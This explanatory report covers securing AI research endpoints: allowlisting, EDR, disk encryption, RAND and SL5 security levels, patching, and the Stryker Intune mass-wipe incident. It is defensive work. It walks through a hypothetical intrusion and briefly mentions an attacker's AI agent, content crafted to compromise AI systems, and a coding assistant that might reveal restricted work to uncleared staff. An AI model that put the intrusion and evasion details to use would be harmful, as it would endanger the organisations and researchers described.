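# Endpoint hardening, application allowlisting and detection on AI research machines

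## What is being protected, and what are the four controls?

Endpoints are the laptops, workstations and phones that people use directly, as opposed to the servers behind them. At organisations that develop AI, they include research machines, on which staff write, run and debug machine-learning experiments. Four controls are common on these machines. Managed configuration sets and checks a machine's settings from a central server. Disk encryption makes a stolen drive unreadable, application allowlisting lets only approved programs run, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) records activity so that defenders can notice an intruder and act. Banks and government offices use all four, but the controls are harder to apply to research machines because a researcher's ordinary work is largely running code that nobody in the organisation has seen before.

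### The research machine

A typical researcher has a laptop and a Linux workstation with one or more GPUs, the graphics processors that run most machine learning. She logs in to the code repository, the chat system and the cloud account, and each gives her browser a session token, a short string that proves she has logged in. To try an idea from a new paper, she installs the paper's code, which pulls in several dozen packages written by strangers. She tests it in a notebook, a document in which she can write and run fragments of Python one at a time. One step is too slow, so she compiles a small GPU program, which creates a new executable file. On the workstation, she starts a container (a bundle holding a program and everything it needs to run) and updates the GPU driver, part of which runs with the operating system's highest privileges. Meanwhile, an AI coding agent edits files and runs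 commands under her account.

Nearly all of this would be alarming on an accountant's laptop, but it is routine on an AI research machine, so security staff have to pick out the one bad program among hundreds of new harmless ones.

For most intruders, credentials are the most valuable thing on the machine. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, analysed machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages in late 2025. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reported 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, many of them in several copies. GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on about 44% of the machines and over a hundred on 5%. SC Media reported that 3,760 of the secrets still worked at the time of the analysis. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because they cover the machines one attack reached, not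 a sample of AI researchers' machines. Coding agents probably increase the number of secrets on a machine. GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, argues that agents need local credentials to connect across systems; he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the mechanism is clear. Session tokens are particularly useful to a thief, who can often copy one to skip both the password and the second login step.

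Research code also needs protection. RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, expects AI developers at the second of its five security levels or above to keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, only on servers, so weights should not be on a laptop at all. The know-how behind the model can't be confined in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, notes that researchers' code sits on developers' hard drives, in documents and in collaboration tools. It concludes that conventional attacks such as endpoint compromise, which are often only an intermediate step in stealing weights, become primary threats to this know-how.

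Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. These limits work because weights are enormous. They would not catch a training method, which may fit in a few lines, or even tens of thousands of lines of code, which come to a few megabytes.

The value of such code depends on who steals it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone who also has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

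The machine also gives access to larger systems. The researcher's account can start jobs on a GPU cluster and read shared storage, and whoever controls her laptop can often do the same. In May 2026 a package attack compromised two employee devices at OpenAI and led to the theft of credential material from its code repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

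Hardening machines protects against only some of the ways to lose all this. It cannot stop a researcher from talking, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence (bribery, planted employees, indiscreet conversation).

### Five stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts intruders' methods by the goal each one serves. The October 2026 version has 15 such goals for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Five of them are enough to follow most intrusions on a research machine. The descriptions below draw on the longer definitions that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes:

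- Arrival ("initial access" in the catalogue): the intruder gains a first foothold, for instance through a deceptive email or a poisoned download.
- Execution: the intruder's code runs on the machine.
- Persistence: the intruder arranges to keep access through restarts and password changes, perhaps by adding a program that starts with the computer. Software or altered firmware left behind for this purpose is an implant.
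- Credential theft: the intruder collects passwords, keys and tokens.
- Onward movement ("lateral movement"): the intruder uses what the machine offers to enter and control other systems.

Real intrusions do not always follow this order. A program that copies every key within a few seconds and sends them off does not need persistence, and someone who steals an unencrypted laptop can read its files without running anything on it. The step from credential theft to onward movement deserves the most attention because it changes what defenders can observe. CISA notes that legitimate credentials make intruders harder to detect, and that moving between systems with valid logins and the operating system's own tools may be stealthier than installing new tools. An intruder who has copied a token may also be able to use it from a different computer, in which case nothing further happens on the research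 machine for any control to catch.

### The four controls

Managed configuration means settings that an organisation imposes on its machines from a central server and checks for compliance. Typical settings force software updates within a few days, lock the screen after some idle minutes and restrict who may change the system. The control first helps at arrival, because forced updates close flaws for which a fix already exists, and exploiting such flaws is the first attack method on RAND's list. It can make persistence harder by denying ordinary accounts the right to alter system files. It also helps against onward movement if company servers refuse logins from any machine that the central server has not marked as healthy. Organisations usually also use managed configuration to deploy the other three controls.

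Disk encryption scrambles everything on the drive and releases the key when an authorised user starts or unlocks the machine. It protects only against physical theft and the credential theft that would follow. Anthropic lists device theft, malware and phishing among the ways attackers might compromise employee devices. Encryption does nothing against malware and phishing, because once the researcher has unlocked the drive, every program running under her account, including an intruder's, can read her files unencrypted.

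Application allowlisting lets only approved programs run. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which uses the older name, defines the list as the applications and components that an organisation has authorised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a robust version covers software libraries, scripts, installers and drivers as well as ordinary programs. It does not count a company app store, because offering approved software does not stop anyone from running something else. Allowlisting acts at execution and again at persistence, since an implant that starts with the computer has to pass the same check each time. A log of blocked programs can also warn defenders that somebody is trying to run unapproved software. Its weak point is the software already on the list. CERT NZ's *Enable application control*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency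 team, warns that an approved application with a vulnerability is an easy path for an attacker. On a research machine, the approved list nearly always includes the Python interpreter, which runs whatever instructions a text file contains.

EDR is software that records activity on a machine, raises alerts and lets defenders act on the machine remotely, for instance by cutting it off from the network. The White House memorandum on how US agencies should adopt EDR, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), describes it as combining continuous monitoring and data collection with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities". EDR acts at all four stages from execution onward, which makes it the broadest of the controls. But it mostly detects activity that has already begun, so its value depends on how quickly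 someone responds, usually the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads the alerts. Young credits EDR with the visibility needed against phishing, advanced intruders and malware that changes form from copy to copy, but gives no test results. EDR also runs on the machine that the intruder is trying to control, and MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry, "defense impairment", for attempts to break security tools.

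### Attackers and security levels

Whether these controls are enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation |
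|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
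| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND places insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against the category's other attackers, even though a disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars.

Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection model weights need against it. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND defines SL5 more tentatively, as a system that someone could credibly argue would stop most of the attacks to which the strongest states give top priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel set of levels for research code and know-how. Both scales rest more on expert judgement than on measurement, and the experts RAND consulted agreed far more about what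 OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

Common malware belongs near the bottom of the table. Its makers send much the same program to thousands of people and take whatever they can sell. With so many copies in circulation, security companies soon obtain one and update their products to detect it. A state-grade implant, which a state service makes or buys for chosen targets, may exist on only a handful of machines. It often arrives through a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a fix. RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target, and observes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

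Price is a poor guide to how rare such attacks are. RAND gives the example of a flaw that gives control of the Chrome browser, which one might estimate costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has a stock of such flaws can use the same one many times, so the next target costs it far less. Public evidence probably also understates the problem, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed knew of state operations, most of which had never become public.

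Not every attack by a state is state-grade, however. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard made a useful distinction between state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which it covered, and those that target the company specifically with novel attack chains, which it did not.

### One intrusion, followed through

Suppose someone posing as a collaborator on a workshop paper messages a researcher and recommends a small tool for finding slow spots in training code. She downloads it to her laptop, which is the arrival stage of the attack. Managed configuration could have blocked the download by allowing software only from an internal catalogue, though few research groups would tolerate that rule for long. Disk encryption doesn't help, because the drive is unlocked while she is using the laptop.

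When she runs the tool, allowlisting in lockdown mode, the setting that blocks unknown programs instead of only recording them, would end the intrusion. If the tool had been a Python script, a rule that checks only program files would have allowed it, because the program running would be Python. EDR might raise an alert, but a new program that reads many files is not unusual on her laptop.

The tool then sets itself to start with the computer. EDR can record the change, and a new startup entry created by a program downloaded an hour ago is a better clue than anything so far. Next, the tool copies her cloud token and the key she uses to reach the GPU cluster. EDR could catch this if it flags an unfamiliar program opening a store of keys and someone in the SOC reads the alert that evening rather than on Monday.

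By then the intruder may be trying the token from a rented server abroad, where EDR on the laptop can't record the activity. Managed configuration helps again here, because a cluster that accepts logins only from recognised machines would reject the rented server. The intruder could then work through her laptop instead, but that is slower, and EDR would record the activity.

Which controls matter most depends on how the attack begins. If the thief takes the laptop from a café table while it is switched off, disk encryption provides nearly all the protection. If a state service reaches her through a zero-day in her browser, there may be no download and no new program file. Allowlisting doesn't block the intruder's code because it runs inside an application that is already allowed, and the latest updates don't help because no fix exists. EDR could still catch the browser reading her cluster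 key, unless the service has bought the same EDR product and practised evading it.

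## What do AI labs and security standards expect of these controls?

RAND's 2024 study lists measures for each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5), and many of them apply to staff devices. The lists are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 also does everything listed for SL1 and SL2. RAND compiled them in consultation with about thirty security and AI experts and presents each as an estimated minimum for its level, not a certifiable standard. The table sorts the main device measures by control.

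| Level | Configuration and updates | Disk encryption | Which software may run | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases; screens lock after about 60 seconds idle | None listed | Security team checks the reputation of important software before adopting it | Antivirus or similar |
| SL2 | Security updates within 7 days, with no access for devices that miss the deadline | 256-bit encryption on all company devices | Nothing new | Extended detection and response (XDR); qualified responders on call at all hours |
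| SL3 | Critical updates within 2 days; devices must comply with policy before joining the network | Encryption becomes a condition of network access | Inventory of all installed software; problem software removed or blocked | Nothing new on staff devices |
| SL4 | Stripped-down devices, such as Chromebooks, for sensitive access | Nothing new | Strict allowlisting on devices with access | Continuing searches for signs of compromise on every device with access |
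| SL5 | Nothing new on staff devices | Nothing new | Only software built in-house or supplied by an extremely reliable source | Nothing new on staff devices |

XDR combines the records that EDR collects on each machine with records from other places, such as email and the network. With XDR, an organisation at SL2 already has managed configuration, disk encryption and detection, which are three of the four controls. RAND also says that staff should keep personal activities off work devices and avoid unprotected Wi-Fi, and that anyone who loses a laptop should be able to report it easily and without blame, so that the security team can deactivate it remotely. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2.

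SL3 relies more on technical enforcement and less on instructions to staff. USB ports reject unapproved devices, and links in external emails are disabled. A laptop without the required security software can't join the network, and RAND applies the same rule to printers and thermostats.

SL3 uses a blocklist, which stops only programs that someone has already banned, so an unfamiliar program can still run. At SL4, each new application needs a thorough security review unless there is an important business need for it. RAND concedes that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. The exception for business needs could still permit these platforms, but the list of allowed applications would then include software that had failed its review.

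The stripped-down devices at SL4 give an intruder less to attack and also make detection easier. Ordinary activity on a Chromebook is so limited that anything unexpected stands out, and the security team has time to investigate it. On a research machine, unexpected activity is routine. A researcher could use a Chromebook to reach a remote workstation, but that workstation would still have to run her new code.

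RAND's experts agreed less about these higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

RAND also accounts for the possibility that the device measures fail. From SL3 onward, it tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. At SL4, it recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that guards the weights. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled several employees' machines could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

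### Anthropic's allowlisting, and Australia's

Anthropic's May 2025 document on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) lists compromised employee devices first among six routes to the company's model weights. ASL-3 is a tier of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tier below already included disk encryption and procedures for lost devices. For ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including "binary allowlisting", which checks compiled program files before they run. The document's endpoint measures also include managed laptop configurations, device health monitoring and EDR.

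Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and EDR together block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. It cites industry experience but gives no test results or count of the machines covered. It also does not explain how the allowlisting rule treats Python scripts or how a researcher gets a new program approved, and these details determine much of what allowlisting can stop on a research machine. The company says it is still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but does not say which controls have them.

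ASL-3 excludes both targeted attacks by states and insiders recruited by a state. Anthropic's stated reason is that it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm, not that they are too hard to stop. This argument is reasonable for weapons, since a capable state has its own weapons scientists, but it is much weaker for a state that wants the model, or the research behind it, to catch up in AI.

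The attackers that ASL-3 covers, mainly criminal groups, corporate spies and less privileged insiders, roughly match those at RAND's SL3. RAND asks only for an inventory and a blocklist at that level, so Anthropic adopted allowlisting a level earlier than RAND recommends. The two versions of allowlisting may differ considerably in strictness, though, because RAND's includes a security review of each application and Anthropic does not describe one.

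Australia's government introduces allowlisting, which it calls application control, earlier still. It is one of the Essential Eight, a set of basic defences on which organisations rate themselves at maturity levels from zero to three. In the November 2023 version, level one requires application control on workstations, but only in user profiles and temporary folders, where downloaded malware often lands. Level two extends it to the rest of the workstation and to internet-facing servers. Level three adds the remaining servers and also controls drivers, the software that operates hardware. The Essential Eight does not include disk encryption or EDR.

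The Australian scheme introduces allowlisting at its lowest level and widens it at higher ones, whereas RAND delays it until an organisation can apply it strictly. Starting early makes sense in an office where the same few dozen programs run every day. It would be harder on a research machine, even at level one, because researchers typically install packages and compile programs in their own user folders.

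### Why research ideas stay on endpoints

Keeping model weights off laptops is the simplest way to protect them if a laptop is compromised, and RAND recommends this from SL2 upwards. However, Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI developers, said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

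RAND's SL3 bars even authorised researchers from reading the weights directly. One suggested design is a server that accepts any code a researcher uploads but returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to extract, but four megabytes of research code would take ten hours and a written description of a training method a few seconds. Ideas also have to circulate more widely than weights. RAND notes that many people need to know the details of a model's architecture, from the researchers improving it to the engineers making it run efficiently.

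Even a perfect limit on that server would not protect the ideas already on researchers' machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think defenders should both harden the many endpoints likely to hold ideas and reduce the number of such endpoints.

The second task mostly means compartmentalisation, which divides research so that few people and machines hold the complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle of protecting ideas and make it stricter from their second level to their fifth. They still think some spread of ideas across endpoints is unavoidable, because researchers have to read one another's code to improve it, and they work at home, at conferences and while travelling.

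Their scale lets an organisation protect weights and ideas to different levels, for example SL4 for weights and the second level for ideas. That might be sensible if the weights are the more likely target, but it could leave the laptops that hold the research with little more than updates, encryption and detection. The first two levels for ideas disrupt daily work little. The third adds formal data classification and network segmentation. At the fourth and fifth, measures such as isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication would change how the organisation works, and the authors expect them to conflict with productivity more than the measures for weights do.

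Experts in that study rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed credentials and attacking through software packages, both everyday risks on a research machine. Security staff at AI companies raised a newer concern, that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the codebase might reveal restricted work to an employee who isn't cleared for it. Allowlisting and EDR would probably miss this because the assistant is an approved program reading files it has permission to read.

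### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements name the security chief of OpenAI, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

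The draft has no baseline for ordinary staff laptops. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, chips with new security features and staff vetting, and leaves most other controls to existing government standards and later versions. But it restricts which machines can reach protected work, which includes research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models.

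All of that work would move to a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff could use it only from "Red Zones", rooms built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. A Red Zone normally has no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and every machine connects by cable. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A researcher could presumably keep an ordinary laptop for email and public papers, but it could not connect to the protected network.

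Inside that network, Thiergart and colleagues set apart "Weight Enclaves", the only systems with direct access to the most sensitive models. The enclaves have the strictest allowlisting rule described here, under which nothing runs unless the organisation has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it. The draft also bans interactive coding, which would rule out notebooks. The ban would most hinder people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often don't know what they will want to examine next.

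Most research would take place on the wider network, under looser rules. Code that has not had a full human review may run there in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This arrangement is intended mainly for AI models that write and run their own experiments. New material from outside would first go to a separate staging area for automated screening, and people would review anything suspicious. Researchers could therefore no longer install packages straight from the internet. By the proposal's own account, no current screening method reliably catches content that a sophisticated attacker has crafted to compromise AI systems.

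The draft calls for organisations to apply allowlisting "principles" to software outside the confined machines, including researchers' coding tools, while "balancing development velocity with security". It doesn't specify how new tools get approved or how quickly.

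## How is a machine's configuration managed, and what if the management system is hijacked?

A central server that manages configuration, such as Microsoft's Intune, can change settings, install software and erase data on every machine enrolled in it. An intruder who takes over the server gains the same powers, as happened at the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026.

### From enrolment to refused access

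Enrolment ties a machine to the organisation's management server. An employer can register a new Mac or Windows laptop by its hardware identity before anyone opens the box. When the researcher first connects it to the internet, the laptop contacts Apple or Microsoft, which directs it to the employer's server. On other machines, someone must install the management software by hand. Enrolment also needs protection, because an intruder with a stolen password could try to enrol their own computer and pass it off as a company machine. Microsoft's security checklist for Intune includes notifying users of new enrolments.

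The server then sends configuration profiles, which are lists of settings that the operating system applies and ordinary users can't change. One profile might turn on disk encryption, another set an update deadline, and a third point package managers at an approved source.

The machine also receives a device certificate, a digital identity document signed by the organisation. Its matching private key is ideally stored in a security chip that never releases it. To identify the machine, a server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the key, and the server checks the signature against the certificate. A thief who copies every file on the disk can't produce that signature on another computer. But malware on the machine may be able to use the chip to sign, so the certificate shows which machine is connecting but not who controls it.

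For health checks, the management software regularly reports facts such as the operating system version and whether encryption and EDR are on, and the server marks the machine as compliant or not. Most of these facts come from the machine's own operating system, so an intruder who controls it can falsify them. Attestation is harder to falsify. The security chip records a fingerprint of each component that loads at startup and signs the record, which a server can compare with the expected one. But this covers only startup, so it won't reveal an intruder who arrives later.

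The last step makes access depend on the earlier ones. When the researcher opens the code repository, the company's login service checks her identity, the device certificate and the latest health result, and issues a session token only if all three pass. A machine that fails can usually reach little more than instructions for fixing the problem.

This arrangement has two common gaps. Health results may be several hours old, and some credentials never pass through the login service. If a GPU cluster accepts a researcher's long-lived SSH key (a file that replaces a password for remote connections), the key may work from any computer, including one that would fail the health check. The organisation can close the second gap by having the login service check the machine before issuing a credential that lasts only a few hours.

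### macOS, Windows and Linux

Apple and Microsoft both build management into their operating systems. If an employer registered a Mac at purchase, it can stop even a user with administrator rights from removing the management profile. Windows offers a particularly wide range of settings. Microsoft also signs the drivers that hardware makers submit, so strict startup checks rarely interfere with a GPU.

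Most GPU workstations run Linux, where central management is usually weaker. No single company controls Linux, and its distributions (the packaged versions of Linux) differ in how they store settings and install updates. Intune supports only a few distributions and offers far fewer settings for them than for Windows. Many organisations instead use tools made for servers, such as Ansible or Puppet, which restore configuration files to a required state each time they run. Many researchers have full administrator rights because they install drivers, and those rights also let them change a file back or switch the tool off.

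The organisation may therefore have the least control over the machine with the most interesting work on it. A sensible compromise is to keep email and general browsing on a well-managed laptop and let the workstation reach only the few internal systems that experiments need.

### Administrator rights, verified boot and peripherals

Removing standing administrator rights limits what malware can do when a researcher runs it by mistake. Without those rights, the malware generally can't switch off EDR, load a driver or alter system files, but it can still read everything the researcher can, including her tokens.

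Researchers can install most Python packages in their own folders without administrator rights, but they need those rights to install GPU drivers and to run containers in the usual setup. In that setup, permission to start a container is close to full control of the machine. An organization can grant administrator rights for one task at a time. In April 2026 Microsoft expanded an Intune feature in which support staff approve a user's request to run a program as administrator. This works well for a monthly driver update, but someone who rebuilds her system software every afternoon would find it tiresome and would probably end up with an exemption.

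Verified boot checks each piece of software that loads at startup. The firmware (the code built into the machine's hardware) checks the signature on the first program it loads, that program checks the core of the operating system, and the core checks the drivers. This means an intruder can't simply replace one of these pieces to gain control before EDR starts. The checks rely on firmware that hasn't been tampered with, so they protect much less against an implant in the firmware itself.

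GPU workstations often break this chain. On Linux, the installer for NVIDIA's driver commonly compiles part of the driver on the machine to match the installed kernel. The compiled part has no signature that the machine already trusts, so the major distributions refuse to load it when verified boot is on, and the GPU stops working. Many online guides suggest turning verified boot off, which gets the GPU working again but removes the protection.

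One better option is to use the ready-made NVIDIA drivers with valid signatures that some distributions supply, though these may be older than the version a researcher wants. She can also create her own signing key and set the machine to trust it, but if she leaves the key on the workstation, an intruder with administrator rights can use it to sign a malicious driver. An organisation with many similar workstations can avoid this by compiling and signing the drivers on a separate, well-guarded server.

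Peripheral rules guard against attackers who can physically reach the machine or persuade someone to plug in a device. A USB device may carry malware, copy files or pose as a keyboard and type commands. Blocking USB storage is easy on an office laptop, but research teams use external drives for large datasets, and robotics groups connect cameras and circuit boards all day, so they need a list of permitted devices. These lists usually rely on the identity each device reports, which a purpose-built device can fake.

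### Patching after the surge in AI-found flaws

A fix protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers target those who haven't, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what its maker repaired. AI has increased the number of flaws people find, and so the number of fixes to install. It may also shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attacks, as CISA warned in June 2026 when it issued new patching rules for US federal agencies.

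The rules sort flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The most dangerous flaws need a fix within three days, but accounts differ on which flaws those are. The Record, a security news site, reported that meeting three of the four criteria is enough, while Paubox, an email security company, wrote that a flaw must meet all four. The difference matters for laptops, which rarely accept connections from the public internet. If attackers were already exploiting a browser flaw automatically to take full control, the three-day deadline would apply under The Record's reading but probably not under Paubox's.

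Less serious flaws get two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Paubox. Agencies had 180 days to adopt the rules, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, set the same date for its matching rules. Other companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA has urged them to adopt similar policies, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

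Organisations patch much more slowly than any of these deadlines require. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by Paubox, found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures include servers and old equipment that are harder to update than a laptop, so a well-run AI developer should do better, but it would have to be much faster to meet RAND's deadlines of seven days at SL2 and two days for critical updates at SL3.

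Browsers can easily meet a two-day deadline because they update themselves and need only a quick restart. Updating the system core or GPU driver usually means restarting the whole workstation, which stops any training run in progress. The new driver may also be incompatible with the researcher's machine-learning libraries. A forced restart loses much less work if the run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies from which it can resume. CISA's sorting also helps because it reserves the most disruptive deadlines for a small share of flaws.

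In some cases, CISA also requires agencies to check whether an intruder got in before the fix. Updating a program closes the flaw but doesn't remove an implant that an intruder has already installed through it.

### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, intruders erased a large number of computers and phones at Stryker, a maker of surgical equipment and hospital beds with about 56,000 employees. An anonymous source told Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, that the intruders appeared to have used Intune's remote-wipe command, which employers normally use on lost devices.

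TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays more detail from a source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. The source said the intruders took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account (the most powerful kind in a Microsoft environment) and sent the wipe commands from the new account. According to Specops Software, a password security company that summarised the same reporting, the commands went out between about 5 and 8 a.m. UTC.

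These accounts don't explain how the intruders got the first administrator's login, or how they then created a Global Administrator, which the standard Intune administrator role does not allow. Either the stolen account had more rights than its owner's job required, or the intruders took another step that nobody has described.

Stryker sent more than 5,000 workers home in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. It had to take orders by hand, and its *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledged that shipping delays had forced some surgeries using personalised products to be rescheduled. People posting as employees on Reddit said they had lost personal data from their own phones, which they had enrolled to read work email. One could no longer get into many accounts because the phone had supplied the login codes, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device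 Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*. Nobody has confirmed those posts, but if staff need their enrolled phones to log in, one wipe command can erase both their machines and the phones they need to get back in.

Estimates of the number of devices range from thousands to more than 200,000:

- Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, wrote of "thousands of company devices".
- Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, put the number in the tens of thousands.
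- BleepingComputer's anonymous source said almost 80,000.
- Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices.

Stryker's updates don't include a device count. A total of 80,000 would be about 1.4 devices per employee, which is plausible for a company that manages both laptops and phones, but the figure comes from one unnamed person. Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. It also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no evidence of that, according to TechRadar.

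Early news reports described this as an attack without malware, and Stryker agreed for twelve days. On 23 March the company corrected its account, saying that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although the file couldn't spread. The US Justice Department had already called the incident a "destructive malware attack". The reports of a wipe through Intune remain credible, and the correction suggests that the intruders also tried to avoid notice beforehand.

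The Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim the attack, and the department has seized that site and three others. Even so, nothing in the public accounts points to a state-grade implant or a zero-day. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* (2026), a notice to US water utilities, attributes the damage to misuse of a trusted platform rather than a conventional software flaw. Faster patching would probably not have prevented it.

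By 9 April Stryker's factories were fully operational again. The company reported a material effect on its first-quarter results but expected none on its forecast for the year, according to the trade publication MassDevice.

An intruder who wanted an AI developer's research could use the same powers to install one program on one researcher's laptop, where it would arrive as trusted company software. They might also be able to add the program to the allowlist or weaken EDR, since the settings for both usually reach the laptop through the same server. They would have little reason to wipe anything, and a single installation would be much harder to notice than thousands of wiped machines.

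### CISA's advice and the limits of a second approval

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) issued an alert with three main recommendations, drawing on guidance Microsoft (2026) had just published. CISA intends the principles to apply to other management products as well as Intune.

The first safeguard is least privilege, which means each administrator should be able to take only the actions, and reach only the devices, that their job requires. Health-ISAC's *Best Practices*, written for healthcare organisations, recommends removing permission to wipe devices in bulk from everyday roles and limiting each administrator to a tagged group of devices. At an AI developer, a help-desk worker who resets phones should not be able to install software on research machines.

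Powerful roles can also be temporary. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) suggests that Intune administrators activate their role for at most four hours at a time, and Global Administrators for one hour and only with a colleague's approval. Intune administrators would not need approval, only a fresh login check and a written reason. An intruder who fully controls an Intune administrator's account could provide both, so the protection depends on how hard the login is to steal.

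CISA's second recommendation is therefore phishing-resistant login. A fake website can collect a password and a six-digit code and immediately use both on the real site. A hardware security key signs a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. The key doesn't help if malware copies the session token after a genuine login. Microsoft partly addresses this by advising administrators to connect only from compliant devices, and those with the most privileges to use separate, more tightly secured workstations.

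The third recommendation is to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, one administrator requests a wipe and gives a reason, another approves it, and the first then completes it. Organisations can also apply the rule to apps, scripts, security policies and changes to administrators' roles. Nobody can approve their own request, and requests expire if nobody acts on them within three days. Intune doesn't notify approvers, so in an emergency someone has to call them.

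Requiring a second administrator's approval would stop an intruder who has taken over one ordinary administrator's account, and it would catch many honest mistakes. It might not have stopped the Stryker attack, because a Global Administrator can create a second account, make it an approver and approve the request from there, and the intruders reportedly had a Global Administrator account. Reinhard (2026) lists this limit in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, but still writes that the measure would have stopped the attack "dead in its tracks". The extra steps would have slowed the intruders down and left more traces, which might have been enough to stop the attack if someone was watching at five in the morning.

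Reinhard also warned that the rule didn't cover automated requests from applications, which have their own credentials. Microsoft has since extended the rule to these requests, though an organisation can exempt a particular application if a second administrator approves. Exemptions are risky because attackers steal such credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a state-backed group that used an AI agent to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, an IT software supplier, and abused application credentials across customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

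The second-approval rule covers only changes, so a spy with a stolen account can still read whatever that account can see, such as which laptop belongs to whom. Microsoft's description of the script category mentions only Windows devices, so the rule may not cover scripts for researchers' Macs and Linux machines. An approver may also accept a request to install a harmless-looking tool on one laptop, even if they would question a request to erase 80,000 laptops.

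Another safeguard limits the number of wipes. According to WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, Workspace ONE, a rival to Intune, can pause the remaining wipes once a set number of devices have been erased within a certain period, until an administrator releases them. This could greatly reduce the damage from a mass wipe, but not from an intruder targeting a single machine.

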